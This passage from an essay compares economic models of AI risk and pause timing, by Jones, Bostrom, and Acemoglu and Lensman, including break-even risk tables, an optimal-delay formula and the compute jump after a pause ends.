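Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the expected loss is 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should run the AI. If the risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent, and they should switch it off immediately.

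At a risk of 1 percent, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have a better life to lose, so when they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, they should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling improves life by only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have taken a total risk of 4 percent.

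In his second model, people decide once whether to adopt AI, and the whole risk comes at that moment. The table gives the highest risk they should accept:

| Benefit of each doubling of consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

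In the lower two rows, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because well-being approaches a ceiling. Longer lives justify much more risk, because halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in this model, and the second century is worth about as much as the first. Economists generally favor the assumptions in the lower rows, so on Jones's account the case for taking big risks depends far more on medicine than on abundance.

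Jones calls his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up". His models compare using AI with giving it up, and leave out the option of waiting until it is safer, which he acknowledges may be best. This omission matters most when the models count the welfare of future generations. In one of his examples, doubling everyone's lifespan forever is worth up to a 50 percent risk of extinction. But if people could wait ten years and then get the same lifespans at a lower risk, nearly all those future people would be better off. Houlden (2024) added pauses to Jones's model in an extension also called *The AI Dilemma*. In the corrected code, released in August 2025, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

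### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He considers only people who are already alive. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would therefore raise life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

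These limits compare launching now with never launching, so they say little about a pause. For that, Bostrom has a model in which safety research steadily reduces the risk. The best delay in years is:

ln(p × (m + r) / (m − n)) / r

Here p is the risk if people launch now, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m and n are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. A short delay is favored both when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. In most cases he recommends waiting a few years at most.

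That result depends heavily on the annual death rate, m. Bostrom sets it at 2.5 percent, which matches 40 remaining years of life if people are equally likely to die at any age. But most deaths come late in life, and only 0.75 percent of people die each year, so his model makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, his formula gives a delay of about eight months with m at 2.5 percent and 11 years with m at 0.75 percent. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, but even at 1 percent the formula gives nearly nine years.

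Bostrom's advice on when to pause depends less on this number. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers build a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system and use it in the research. He therefore favors moving quickly to that point, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. This is risky because developers would already have the system on their computers during the pause. The Hugging Face breach began in a test environment, and a stronger system might do far more damage.

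Many readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rejected its whole approach. Jan Kulveit objected that counting living people's own healthy years ignores their wishes for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Others pointed out that AI could bring fates worse than death, and that ordinary medical research might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that he didn't endorse the narrow view as a complete ethics and was working out what it implies. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait.

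He also thinks older people should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less time to wait. Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that, at 58, he finds accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances because he fears it will kill him before he reaches 65.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on gradual adoption

AI could also do lasting harm without killing everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If those harms emerge, some industries that have adopted the technology can't stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society should introduce the technology in the least dangerous industries first and extend it to others as confidence grows.

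In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. If the disaster happens, half of the industries using the technology at that point cannot stop using it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

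A technology that would bring faster growth should be adopted more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the future so rich that a few years' delay gives up only a small part of the total. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they bear only some of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it has proved safer elsewhere.

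This is a stronger argument for limiting the use of AI than for halting its training. The timetable is also based on the assumption that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, which may be wrong. If people learn mainly by using it, they will learn much less while they wait.

### Whether people would use the time well

Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for a pause to have been worthwhile, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a two-year delay would be well worth it by the break-even calculation, even if AI would have saved everyone who died during the delay.

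The usual reply is that institutions could have used the time in 2023 even if alignment researchers couldn't. Governments didn't need powerful models to start registering chips, developing tamper-resistant monitors or clarifying antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett had published their plan for coordinated pauses by that September. *Radical Optionality* argues generally for building the capacity to govern AI before anyone is sure it will be needed. Political institutions also need an early start because they are slow. Amodei himself, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens them to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a day to say hello.

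But governments could have done all this while companies kept training, and six months would not have been enough to finish it. The reply is therefore a good argument that governments should have started work in 2023, but a weaker one that companies should have paused. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, even Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of AI very seriously, calls the 2023 letter a mistake.

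Extra time could also help people learn to check AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI's ability to do work is growing faster than people's ability to verify it. Using AI to check AI creates false confidence if both miss the same errors. During a pause, companies could train more human experts and build better auditing tools. They could also waste the time by continuing to replace junior staff with existing models, which would leave fewer people to become experts.

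### The jump when a pause ends

Bostrom warns that if chips and methods keep improving during a pause, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends. At recent rates, the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold in a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a sixth. A developer could have about 20 times as much effective compute for its next model after a one-year pause, and nearly 400 times as much after two years.

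The jump after a pause would be dangerous because developers would skip the intermediate models, which researchers and the public could have learned from. It wouldn't by itself make AI more advanced, since developers would have made the same progress without the pause. The jump would probably be smaller than these figures suggest, because a pause would also slow the growth in chips and methods.

Governments could reduce the danger by making developers restart in steps. If developers could double their effective compute only once every three months, with safety tests each time, they would need about 13 months to make up a 20-fold gain, which is a little over four doublings. Officials would find this limit hard to enforce, because much of the gain would come from better methods.

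Limiting chip production and research during the pause would leave less to catch up on afterward, but it would require much more control over companies and scientists. *AI pause will likely backfire* opposes even a worldwide pause, because a government strong enough to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny. That danger is greatest for a long halt that covers research and small computers. A one-year pause enforced by inspectors monitoring the largest data centers would require far less power over people, but it would leave more to catch up on.
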